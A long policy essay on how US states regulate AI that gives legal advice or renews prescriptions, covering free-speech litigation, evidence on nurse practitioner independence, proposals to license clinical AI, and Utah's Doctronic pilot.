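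To qualify for the Texas exception, a company only has to include a one-sentence disclaimer, and it doesn't have to give the state test results or complaint records. This was reasonable for a program whose maker could read every form it might produce, but nobody can read in advance everything a chatbot might write. The exception covers making and selling products, so it is unclear whether it applies to agents. Managing a lawsuit for a client is still the practice of law in Texas, and a company whose agent answers an eviction suit and negotiates with the landlord looks more like a service provider than a seller of software.

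Colorado kept its existing definition, but its regulators adopted a policy of not prosecuting unauthorized practice by AI legal tools that meet certain conditions. A policy is quicker to adopt than a statute, and regulators can tighten the conditions when they see a new kind of failure. However, it gives developers less security, because the regulators can withdraw it. It also does not bind anyone else, so an opponent in Nippon's position could still ask a court to find that the developer had practised law.

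In 2020, Utah's supreme court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services that grants waivers to individual companies, including waivers of the ban on unauthorized practice. Approved companies have to report on complaints and harm. The court's innovation office sorts applicants by how far they depart from ordinary legal practice and monitors those that depart further more closely. Only one company entered the high-innovation category, and it never launched.

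Utah's approach is the only one of the three designed to produce evidence, but it has produced none about the services furthest from ordinary practice. With only one entrant, it is hard to say why. The cost of reporting and the small size of Utah's market may have discouraged companies, but the most likely deterrent is that general-purpose chatbots already answer legal questions in Utah without permission. NCEES's software engineering exam failed for much the same reason. A sandbox will attract companies only if its waivers let them do something that regulators would otherwise stop.

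### Whether the state may license advice at all

The most basic objection to all these laws is that advice is speech, and the First Amendment protects it. The leading test case for lawyers' work is *Upsolve v. James*, which does not involve AI. Upsolve, a nonprofit that made a free bankruptcy app, wanted to train volunteers, including the Bronx pastor John Udo-Okon, to help people answer debt-collection lawsuits. New York provides a check-box form for defendants, but one box is for "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long. The Institute for Justice, which represents the plaintiffs, estimates in *Upsolve v. Letitia James* that up to 90 percent of defendants in these suits never respond, and says that a volunteer who explained the form to a defendant could face four years in jail.

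In 2022 a federal judge stopped New York from enforcing its unauthorized-practice rules against Upsolve, but the Second Circuit cancelled that order in September 2025 (*Upsolve, Inc. v. James*, 2025). The appeals court agreed that the rules restrict speech but held that they do so regardless of the speech's content. The rules therefore need only survive intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

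Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the suit on that basis in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found the rules narrow because they cover only advice to a specific person about that person's own case. Upsolve could publish its whole training guide, including when to tick each box, without breaking the law.

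Upsolve is still litigating. The Supreme Court declined on March 30 to review the Second Circuit's decision, and the case is now back before the Second Circuit (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). Ilya Shapiro, summarizing the Manhattan Institute's filing in *Amicus Brief*, writes that the main question is whether New York must produce evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone. In *Upsolve v. James*, filed for the Cato Institute, Berry and Greenberg (2026) object that the state turns a conversation into a crime solely because of its content.

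Kaplan's distinction between publishing a guide and giving individual advice is awkward for chatbots. A company may put the training guide on a website, but it is giving individual advice once its chatbot uses the same guide to tell one debtor which boxes to tick. The objection that New York has offered no evidence of harm is stronger for software than for volunteers, since a state could test a chatbot on a thousand sample lawsuits and measure how often it picks the wrong box.

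The day after turning Upsolve away, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) for Kaley Chiles, a Colorado counsellor who offers only talk therapy. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a child's transition. The Court held that the law favoured one viewpoint and sent the case back for a much stricter review than the lower courts had applied. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* warns that the decision greatly reduces the professions' power over what their members say.

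*Chiles* is less of a threat to licensing itself. Justice Gorsuch wrote in the majority opinion that licensing laws have traditionally concerned a person's qualifications, not their opinions. Justice Kagan added in a concurrence that a law that restricted speech on a subject regardless of viewpoint would raise a harder question.

In August the Third Circuit considered a version of Kagan's question. Two out-of-state specialists wanted to advise New Jersey patients by video without a licence there. Unlike the Second Circuit, the judges decided that the licensing rule depends on the content of speech, because a diagnosis is a message. They still upheld it, without strict scrutiny, because of its long history. News From The States reported that they traced medical licensing to England in 1518.

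A defence based on history works better for some professions than for others. Medical licensing is older than the United States. Regulation of legal advice outside court has a less consistent history. New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and the Institute for Justice argues that early American courts controlled only who could appear before a judge. Counselling has the shortest history of licensing, with the first state bill in 1976, according to *Chiles*. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, bans on AI therapy may be harder to defend than bans on AI diagnosis.

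It is also unclear whose speech a chatbot's output is, or whether it is speech at all. In a 2025 case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the bots' output was speech. A company could argue that its customers have a right to hear the answers, but that would not help much with Emilie's false licence. A lie about a licence is close to fraud, which the Supreme Court lists among the few kinds of speech without First Amendment protection.

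The free-speech objection is even weaker when an agent acts. Filing an answer in court, accepting a settlement or raising an insulin dose is more than speech, even if the customer asked for it in a chat window.

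## Scope of practice: what nurse practitioners' experience shows

The ban on unauthorized practice keeps unlicensed people out of a profession. Licence holders are also limited by their scope of practice, which is the set of acts their kind of licence permits and the conditions attached to them. A pharmacist who performs surgery breaks the law despite holding a licence. A state that let an AI agent do work reserved for licence holders would have to define its scope of practice, in a field where physicians already practise. States have already done this for nurse practitioners, and economists have studied the results closely.

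### How a statute builds a scope

A nurse practitioner (NP) is a registered nurse with a graduate degree who diagnoses illnesses and prescribes treatment. Physicians train for about twice as long and earn about twice as much.

An NP's scope starts with a list of acts, such as examining patients, ordering tests and prescribing drugs, and conditions then narrow it. West Virginia lets NPs prescribe, but not Schedule II drugs, the most addictive ones with an accepted medical use. Nevada requires two years or 2,000 hours of experience before an NP may prescribe those drugs without a protocol signed by a physician. A statute can also limit the settings in which an NP may work. Supervision rules may require a physician to review charts, be on site, or sign a protocol listing the illnesses the NP may treat. Under a duty to refer, a practitioner must hand over a patient whose problem goes beyond the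 licence. Regulators in some places also let certain practitioners work only on referral, according to *Design, delivery and effectiveness of health practitioner regulation systems*, an international review.

*State Practice Environment*, from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), sorts states into three groups. In full practice states, NPs can do all the acts listed above, including prescribing controlled drugs, and answer only to the nursing board. Reduced practice states require a career-long agreement with another health provider or limit the settings of NP practice. Restricted practice states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider. The labels affect federal funding because a federal rural health programme scores states on AANP's map, according to the national council of state nursing boards (NCSBN, 2026).

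### What happened when states loosened the rules

Most studies compare states that gave NPs independence with states that did not, before and after the change. One of these, *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes* (Traczynski and Udalova, 2018), found that routine checkups became more frequent and that emergency room use fell among patients with conditions that good outpatient care can usually manage.

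Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that stricter scope-of-practice rules raised the price of a well-child visit by 3 to 16 percent. When nurse practitioners had more independence, their wages were higher and physicians' wages were lower. They found no effect on quality, but the quality measures in their 2014 working paper included infant mortality and malpractice premiums, which slightly worse checkups would hardly affect.

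*The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) uses a national household survey to study 14 states that granted nurse practitioners (NPs) full practice authority between 2011 and 2019. People with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to NPs, from a baseline of 0.64. Doctors and NPs diagnosed more chronic disease. However, healthier people rated their own physical health about 0.6 points lower on a 100-point scale, and emergency visits rose very slightly. Ahn could not establish whether NPs were finding illnesses that others had missed, diagnosing too freely, or treating some patients less well.

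Most states widen an NP's scope one privilege at a time, which makes it hard to date a reform. In *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026) therefore looked only at states where the law changed abruptly, and could analyse just three. After adjusting for local conditions, they estimated that primary care visits to NPs rose by about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. In their summary they credit the reforms with better access and outcomes, but their tables give little support for that.

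Opponents have worried most about dangerous prescriptions. In 2020 the AMA warned that a California bill to free NPs from supervision would lead to overprescribing, especially of opioids. *High-Risk Opioid Prescribing and Nurse Practitioner Independence* (Cusimano and Maestas, 2024) compared insurance claims in six states that granted independence with claims in ten neighbouring states that did not. Over the next two years, the monthly rate of opioid prescriptions that overlapped with sedatives and similar drugs barely changed, falling by an estimated 0.03 per 100 people from an average of 0.7.

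Mandatory physician oversight had apparently not been preventing risky prescriptions. Cusimano and Maestas suggest that physicians may have supervised carelessly, or that nurse practitioners may have kept consulting them after the law stopped requiring it.

### What happened to individual patients

The strongest evidence against NP independence comes from emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which began letting NPs work without physician supervision in December 2016. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022, revised 2025) analysed 1.1 million visits to 44 departments.

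The NPs' patients were younger and healthier to begin with than the physicians' patients, but they also stayed a shorter time (120 minutes on average, against 175), cost less, and had fewer preventable hospital stays afterwards. To account for the difference in health, Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at similar times but on days with different numbers of NPs on duty. Departments set their rosters months ahead, so the number of NPs on duty had nothing to do with who fell ill that day, but it strongly affected a patient's chance of seeing one.

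This reversed the result. Seeing an NP lengthened the visit by 11 percent, raised its cost by 7 percent, and increased preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days by 20 percent. The study found no significant difference in deaths. NPs ordered more scans and consulted specialists more often, which is sensible when unsure but takes time and money. Sending a quarter of all patients to NPs would cost the VHA a net $129 million a year, even though NPs earn half as much as physicians. If NPs took only the simplest quarter of cases, the net cost would be about a fifth of that for average cases.

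Individual providers vary widely around these averages. A randomly chosen NP would be more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38 percent of the time. Within each profession, the gap in annual spending between a weaker provider (25th percentile) and a stronger one (75th percentile) was about three times the average gap between the professions.

Cochrane's *What are the effects of hospital care delivered by a nurse* (2026), a systematic review of 82 studies with 28,041 participants, was more favourable. Replacing doctors with nurses in hospitals probably made little or no difference to deaths or quality of life, and may have slightly improved some results, such as diabetes management. The reviewers had low to moderate confidence in the evidence. The largest study had 1,907 participants, too few to detect small differences in rare events.

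### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure different things, as David Chan points out in an interview with the AMA (Smith, in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*). State comparisons measure the effects of changing a whole state's rules, which can include care for people who would otherwise have had none, while the VHA study measures how patients fare when they see an NP instead of a physician.

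Suppose a county's physicians can treat 800 of its 1,000 people with high blood pressure and bring it under control in 70 percent of them, while nurse practitioners (NPs) do so in 60 percent of the people they treat. If NPs treat the 200 people whom nobody was treating, the number under control rises from 560 to 680. If NPs with the same success rate instead take over 400 of the physicians' patients, the number falls to 520.

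The setting also matters, because emergency patients are sicker than most, and Chan says his results may not apply to primary care. Every VHA emergency department must also have a physician on duty at all times, so the study provides little evidence about an NP working alone in a rural clinic. The hospital trials often gave nurses defined tasks, such as running a clinic for one disease, which are easier to learn than handling the full range of emergency cases.

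Overall, the evidence supports giving NPs routine work, especially where patients would otherwise wait for care or not get it. It does not show that NPs can replace physicians in complex cases without drawbacks.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Supporters of licensing AI agents make much the same case as supporters of nurse practitioners. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* under which states would license the companies that run clinical AI. The draft aims to relieve provider shortages, and states that regulation should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions".

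Some lessons from NPs do apply. A board should compare an agent with the care its patients would otherwise get, which in some places is none. It should start with simple cases. It should test each product rather than rely on the label "clinical AI", because VHA providers with the same title differed widely. It should not assume that a supervision requirement protects patients merely because a physician has signed an agreement.

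NPs bring abilities and experience to their work that scope statutes don't cover. Like nurses working under standing orders, they can notice that a patient looks ill, and they can lose their licences. They also worked as nurses before they could prescribe, and experience requirements make sense for them because they retain what they learn. Colorado required 3,600 hours of mentorship. A thousand copies of an AI agent could together complete that many hours in under four hours, but none would have worked through a flu season.

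A board can suspend a bad nurse practitioner while her colleagues keep working, but suspending an agent leaves every patient it serves without care that same day. One faulty update can also affect all of those patients at once. An agent's scope of practice therefore needs limits on how many patients it serves and which versions may be used, limits that no legislature has had to write for nurses.

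### The four roles in the ALEC and Iowa bills

ALEC's draft and the Iowa Legislature's very similar *House Study Bill 766* (2026) divide clinical AI into four roles. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the last column follows ALEC's draft.

| Role | What the system does | Example for blood pressure | Does the operator need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Gives information without suggesting a specific clinical action | Explains what a drug does | No |
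| Advisory | Analyses a patient's data and makes suggestions, which a person decides whether to follow | Suggests a higher dose to a physician | Only for critical or time-sensitive conditions, where people rely on it in place of their own judgement |
| Supervised autonomous | Acts while a licensed person can intervene | Renews a prescription that a physician can cancel | Yes, except for preventive services without orders for drugs, tests or devices |
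| Fully autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without supervision of each case | Chooses and prescribes a drug itself | Always |

The last two roles differ little. A supervisor has to be able to intervene, but neither definition requires the supervisor to review anything, so supervision could be as nominal as some NP agreements apparently were. Iowa's wording requires a licence for supervised autonomous AI only if it treats chronic, noncritical conditions or critical, time-sensitive ones. An ear infection usually fits neither category, so an agent that treated one under supervision would apparently not need a licence.

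Both bills define an agent's scope more loosely than states define an NP's. An act is within scope if neither the bill nor the licence prohibits it, it fits the specifications and intended use that the operator submitted, and it meets the standard of care for a human provider. Much of an agent's scope therefore depends on how the operator describes its product, rather than on a list of acts as it does for nurses. The bills are stricter about controlled drugs, which no agent could prescribe, while 13 of the 14 states in Ahn's study let NPs prescribe them.

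### A sample scope for renewing blood-pressure prescriptions

A board could write a more precise scope. The following invented example is for an agent that renews prescriptions for a clinic. Its numbers are illustrative, and physicians would need to set the real ones.

1. The agent may renew lisinopril, losartan, amlodipine or chlorthalidone, at the dose a clinician last chose, for up to 90 days. It may not start or stop a drug or change a dose.
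2. It may serve up to 2,000 of the clinic's adult patients, if a clinician there has diagnosed their high blood pressure and seen them in the past year. It may not serve anyone who is pregnant or has heart failure or advanced kidney disease.
3. Before each renewal it must have access to the patient's full record, and home readings from the past two weeks that average between 100/60 and 140/90. It must also have a kidney and potassium test from the past year, unless the drug is amlodipine. It must ask about dizziness, fainting, swelling, new medicines and pregnancy.
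4. A named physician must approve the first 200 renewals before they take effect. She must then review 50 a month, chosen at random, and may stop the agent at any time.
5. If a patient reports chest pain, trouble breathing, weakness on one side, or swelling of the face or tongue, the agent must tell the patient to call 911 and alert the clinician on call. It must reach a clinician the same day about fainting, a possible pregnancy, or a reading of 180/120 or higher. It must pass any other request it cannot approve to a clinician within two working days.
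6. A handover is complete only when a clinician accepts it. If the only problem is a missing reading or blood test, the agent may renew the drug for 14 days so that the patient does not run out.
7. After any change to its model or instructions, the agent must start again under rule 4.

For example, a 58-year-old man takes lisinopril, and his blood pressure readings average 134/82. If he had his blood test eight months ago and reports no symptoms, the agent renews the drug for 90 days. If the test was fourteen months ago, the agent renews it for 14 days, and the clinic has to arrange a new test. A woman on the same drug who thinks she may be pregnant speaks to a clinician that day, because lisinopril can harm a fetus.

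Under Rule 3, the agent must ask about swelling because it cannot see the man's ankles. Rule 6 matters because a refusal can also do harm. A patient whose request sits in an unread inbox may stop taking the drug.

Under the Iowa bill, a board could impose a scope like this one, but the operator could disregard its limits for a consenting patient if a physician attested that the patient had, for example, multiple chronic conditions. The VHA study found wider gaps between NPs and physicians for such complicated patients. ALEC's version of the exception lifts only limits on place and on the number of patients, so the list of excluded illnesses would still apply.

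If the agent did well, a board could widen its scope one privilege at a time, as most states did for NPs. Permission to make small dose changes would be an obvious next step, though rule 7 would restart the trial period with every new version of the agent.

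## Proposals to license AI systems or their operators

Before a state could give an AI agent a scope of practice, it would have to decide who receives the licence, what they must prove first, and who can revoke it. Since 2025, two groups of academics, a conservative policy institute and the AMA have each proposed answers to these questions for medicine.

### Licensing the AI system

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, begin with the limits of the FDA's medical device rules. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under those rules, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying spots on a lung scan. A generative model can do many tasks. One company may build it, another may adapt it and others may add plug-ins, so it is often unclear who should be responsible for the result.

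They would license such systems somewhat as states license physicians and nurse practitioners. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, has published their comparison of the two, which gives this procedure:

1. The AI system takes an "AI national board examination" on a set list of skills.
2. It works under supervision at accredited health systems, as a medical resident does.
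3. It receives a licence that lists its functions, the patients it may serve, and how much supervision each function needs.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to use, and can switch the system off if it performs badly there.
5. Every year the system takes an updated test, and the board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board handles complaints. It can put the system on probation, require changes to the model, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it lists its actions in a public database.

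Under the proposal by Bressman and his colleagues, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm from high-risk functions, and the developer for harm from low-risk functions that the system performs more independently. They would prefer a new federal board to run the licensing system. Failing that, the FDA could test systems before release and state medical boards could handle discipline, so developers would not have to apply to fifty states.

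The 2026 proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel covers agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Citing the shortage of physicians, they argue that AI that assists physicians can only help a clinic's existing physicians do more, while an agent that treats patients itself adds capacity.

In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how their licence would work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of the clinic's patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, which might include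 taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing without a clinician. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

A proposed Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department would certify clinical AI systems, and developers' fees would fund the office. States would still set the scope of practice and enforce the rules.

### Licensing the company

The Iowa bill and the ALEC draft, which both set out four roles for clinical AI, are versions of a model act by the Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up. Legislators introduced versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by physician Azra Bihorac. The institute published version 2.0 of the act in August and version 2.1, which keeps the main features, on September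 25.

The act gives the licence to a company. In version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the procedure is as follows:

1. The company applies with proof of malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000, background checks on its main owners, and a plan for transferring patients' records if it closes. It names a physician as medical director if its AI will act on its own.
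2. The director of the state's licensing division has 30 days to check that the application is complete, and then 90 days to decide. An ethics review can add 30 more.
3. If the director misses the deadline, the company receives a provisional licence automatically once it swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. This licence lasts 90 days or until the director decides.
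4. An ordinary provisional licence lasts two years. During that time the director may limit where the company operates, how many patients it serves and which conditions it treats, and may require physicians to review a set number of cases. A company with strong results can apply to finish early.
5. The company receives a full licence if the director finds that its service performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human practitioner. After that it reports on its performance every year.

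The institute wants a deadline because an agency could otherwise block a company by never replying. The automatic licence is shorter than critics might assume, but it could still let a company treat patients for three months before any official had judged its evidence. A director who had not read the application would also be unlikely to have set a limit on patient numbers. A default licence limited to 100 patients, with a physician reviewing every case, would address delays by officials with much less risk.

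The damages cap applies to companies with provisional licences that substantially comply with the act. If an agent missed a retired teacher's stroke, she could recover the full cost of her care, but the state would cap her compensation for pain and disability unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Such caps most affect people without wages to lose, such as children and retired people.

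The medical director oversees the agent's scope, its safety rules and how it hands cases to clinicians. Holding the post does not by itself count as practising medicine on the company's patients, and under the act it creates no automatic liability for what the AI does.

Only the director of the licensing division could discipline the company, and no other state board could restrict the use of its services. The Iowa Legislature's bill would have created a board to grant and revoke the licences. In version 2.0, the board mostly advises, though rules that narrow an agent's scope still need two-thirds of its votes.

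### Authorizing a function

*AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's October 2026 framework poses four questions, covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The framework uses the word "licensure", but Bihorac points to a footnote that defines it as authorization to operate in "a defined clinical capacity", not as a licence to practise medicine.

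Later that month the AMA published a brief on liability, which *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) also covered. Bihorac writes that the AMA would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". This approach is fairer to rushed physicians than the FSMB's 2024 policy.

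The framework would have no legal force unless a legislature or an agency adopted it. The AMA has separately called for the FDA to oversee generative AI according to risk.

| Proposal | Who holds the licence | What they must show | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and co-authors | The AI system | Passes on an AI exam, then a supervised pilot | A digital licensing board, preferably federal |
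| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | The AI system, for one kind of setting | Median human exam scores, then supervised cases | Presumably the new federal office |
| Cicero Institute | The company | Insurance, a bond and state benchmarks, then results that match a human's | The director of the state licensing division |
| AMA | Nobody; the AI system has authorization for a function | Evidence for that function, then continued good performance | Whichever regulator adopted the framework |

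The difference between an authorization and a licence matters less in practice than the larger disagreement over whether a company can have its own patients. An AMA authorization to renew blood-pressure prescriptions and a Bergman licence for the same task could contain identical limits. Under the Cicero act, the company has its own patients, may bill for treating them, and needs no physician to review their cases. The AMA wants every such system to work within a physician-led team.

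### Whether an exam shows that an agent is safe

A licensing exam tests a small part of what a physician needs to know. Boards can trust the result because every candidate has spent years with patients, and because a person with some of the necessary abilities usually has the others. Someone who can diagnose a rare liver disease from a paragraph will almost certainly notice that the chart belongs to a different patient, but an AI system that makes the same diagnosis may not. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas an agent in a clinic has to work out what to ask. A model's training data may also include old exam questions.

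The median score of human candidates is also a low bar for current systems. CHCANYS (2026), the association of New York's community health centres, describes GPT-5, released in August 2025, as performing at or above expert level in health. An exam would keep out weak products but do little to distinguish between strong ones.

Better answers do not always lead to healthier patients either, as the Kenyan trial showed. Bergman draws a similar lesson from the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He says a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients, so each health system has to test the software itself.

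Bergman's proposal includes a supervised period as well as an exam. The supervised period is the better test, but it has to be long. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance that it gets through 500 supervised patients without making one is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. A clinic would have to watch about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such mistake.

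Supervisors of human residents also miss rare mistakes. But at a rate of one dangerous mistake per 1,000 patients, a physician who sees 2,000 patients a year would make about two, while an agent with a million patients would make about 1,000. The length of the supervised period should therefore depend on how many people the agent will later treat. None of the four proposals sets the length this way, although the Cicero act would let the state limit patient numbers at first.

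A regulator can repeat the exam in an afternoon every time an AI model changes, an advantage that exams for people lack.

### When the model changes

A physician who renews her licence is still the person who earned it, but an operator can replace an AI agent's model overnight, which in effect gives the same licence to a different practitioner.

Neither academic proposal fully deals with model updates between tests. Bressman and his co-authors would retest a system once a year, and Bergman's group would renew its licence every year or two. An operator that updated its model every month could run eleven new versions in a row without a retest, although monitoring might catch a sharp decline. Discipline raises the same difficulty, because a model changed on a board's orders would no longer be the version that had passed.

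The question doesn't arise under the Cicero act, since the company stays the same whatever model it uses. The act requires the company to keep an unalterable copy of every version for two years, including the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its instructions, so that the state can replay a decision. This covers only the parts that the company can access, and the act specifically exempts third-party "black box" components such as general-purpose language models. The many operators that build their services on another company's model would have to keep their own instructions but not the model. An investigator who tried to replay a bad prescription months later might find that the model no longer existed.

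A regulator could instead license a particular version and require more retesting for bigger changes. For example, an operator could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past requests for prescription renewals. If the versions disagreed on 60, clinicians could review those cases in a day. The regulator would need to order a new supervised period only if the new version had done worse or the operator had replaced the underlying model. This comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, so it could not replace monitoring. Operators would also need contracts requiring suppliers to warn them before changing a model, and small operators may lack the bargaining power to get them.

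### Who has the duties

Software can follow a confidentiality rule, but it cannot pay damages or be deterred by the threat of losing a licence. An AI system licensed in its own name therefore needs a company or person to bear those consequences. Bressman and colleagues address this by dividing liability among clinicians, hospitals and developers.

This objection is weak against the Cicero act, because a company can have duties. States already license hospitals and pharmacies, and Arizona licenses law firms owned by nonlawyers. Under the act, a company that treats a patient who reasonably relies on its service owes that patient the standard of care and confidentiality that a physician would. If its AI acts on its own, the company also owes the patient loyalty. It may not show advertisements during a consultation, and it may steer patients to its own pharmacy only if that pharmacy is better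 or cheaper for them.

It is less certain whether a company could pay for a widespread failure. The act's example of adequate insurance, $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, is a figure for one human specialist. If a faulty update injured 100 patients and each was owed $250,000, the company would owe $25 million. The director could demand more cover, since under the act insurance should take account of the number of patients.

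Bihorac's main objection is that nobody in the company has to explain a decision. A board can question a physician about a choice, but under the act software makes the choice, and the only physician in the structure, the medical director, is partly protected from discipline. Medical boards would keep their authority over the "independent professional conduct" of individuals, so a board might still discipline a director who approved a reckless scope. But the act also forbids boards to discipline anyone in a way that restricts participation in a licensed AI service, and a director's lawyer would certainly cite that provision.

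Responsible charge in engineering is a better model. A medical director could answer to the medical board for the decisions the director controls: the agent's scope, its rules for handing over patients, and the decision to release each new version. The director would not be at fault for every wrong output. Good physicians might then ask for more money to take the job, and they would have a strong reason to refuse when a company wanted to launch too early.

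### The case for licensing only humans

The AMA's November policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence is one of several attempts to rule out licensed AI. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the Texas association opposed using AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, or as a substitute for a physician in managing care. The association then asked the state's delegates to take the matter to the AMA, whose June policy accepts such tools within a physician-led team. Another resolution, submitted to the AMA (2026) in March, sought model legislation to stop the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". A legislature could create such a licence without the FSMB, so the resolution was aimed at the wrong body.

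Washington State's medical commission is drafting its own policy that only humans can hold a licence. The commission can interpret existing law, but a legislature could override its policy by passing something like the Cicero act. That act creates a new kind of provider and licenses a company rather than making an AI system a physician, so a rule that reserves physicians' licences for humans would not obviously conflict with it. The AMA's June policy is a more effective barrier because it concerns what the AI does.

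Nurses and resident physicians have made the broader case against the act. In *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a teachers' union that also represents nurses, Vicky Byrd of the Montana Nurses Association argues that patients have a right to in-person care from people who know them and can answer for their decisions. She fears the act would give hospitals another reason to understaff. Her association is watching for the bill in Montana. Michael Massey, a family medicine resident in Maryland, expects fewer doctors to choose primary care if AI takes over its routine visits. He also recalls a patient who had missed several appointments and whose dementia, when they met in person, turned out to be worse than anyone had recognised. Massey arranged a return visit within weeks.

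An agent could have spotted the missed appointments sooner than a busy resident, though perhaps not the dementia. The worry about staffing is plausible, but neither Byrd nor Massey offers evidence for it, and an agent cannot displace a physician at a rural clinic that has none. Massey's complaint that nobody would be accountable is fair about individuals but too strong about the company, which must carry insurance and can lose its licence.

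The nurses' point about rural patients is stronger. The exception that lets a company exceed its limits for consenting patients also covers anyone in a shortage area whom a physician refers or vouches for, and those patients are the least likely to have a clinician nearby who would notice a mistake.

Supporters reply that refusing to license AI does not keep patients away from it. The Cicero Institute argues that consumer apps already give medical advice with no oversight, and that a licence would bring insurance and a way to seek compensation. According to CHCANYS, OpenAI has reported that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. State laws have done little to stop this use. *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), a review by the law firm Cooley, found that states still permitted medical chatbots as long as companies filed the required reports and notices. Most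 of the later bans concern therapy.

But the act would not cover most of those apps, because it exempts most AI that only makes suggestions. For example, a company would need a licence for an agent that renews a patient's blood-pressure prescription, but not for a chatbot that advises the patient to stop taking the drug.

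## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

None of these proposals has become law, but Utah has been testing AI prescribing on real patients since around January 2026. The state has promised not to enforce certain rules against a company that follows agreed conditions, but it has not licensed the AI system or its operator. Utah has also published the agreement, some early results and its argument with its own medical board, which makes this the fullest real test so far of how a state might supervise an AI agent that does licensed work.

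### Waiving a rule for one company

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. The office runs a regulatory sandbox for AI in any industry, separate from the supreme court's sandbox for legal services. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs the agreement. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months. The office can extend it twice, by a year each time, and can end it at any time for any reason.

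Utah's first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and video visits with physicians for $39. The two sides signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite its title, and the state announced the pilot in January. The licensing division promised not to treat Doctronic's AI as practising without a licence when it renews a prescription. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.

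The division also promised not to discipline a Doctronic physician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. The signed agreement does not support the office's claim in its FAQ that an accountable practitioner stands behind every order and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". If the pilot reaches its last phase, most renewals will go out under the name of a physician who has never looked at them, and the division could not discipline that physician for a bad one. This is fair to the physician, but a patient would be wrong to think that the person named on the bottle answers to a regulator for that renewal. The patient could still sue, and the state could cancel the agreement.

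### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, her blood-pressure drug. She opens an account with Doctronic, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The AI checks the label against Surescripts, a network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes her case to a physician.

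Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends the prescription to her pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. She or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The renewal costs her $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

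The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. It may renew prescriptions for the 192 drugs listed in the agreement, none of them controlled substances. Most are for long-term conditions, but the list also includes blood thinners, antidepressants and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

The system relies on pharmacy data and on what the patient reports. It can renew a blood-pressure drug without a blood pressure reading.

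Human review decreases over three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI issues renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

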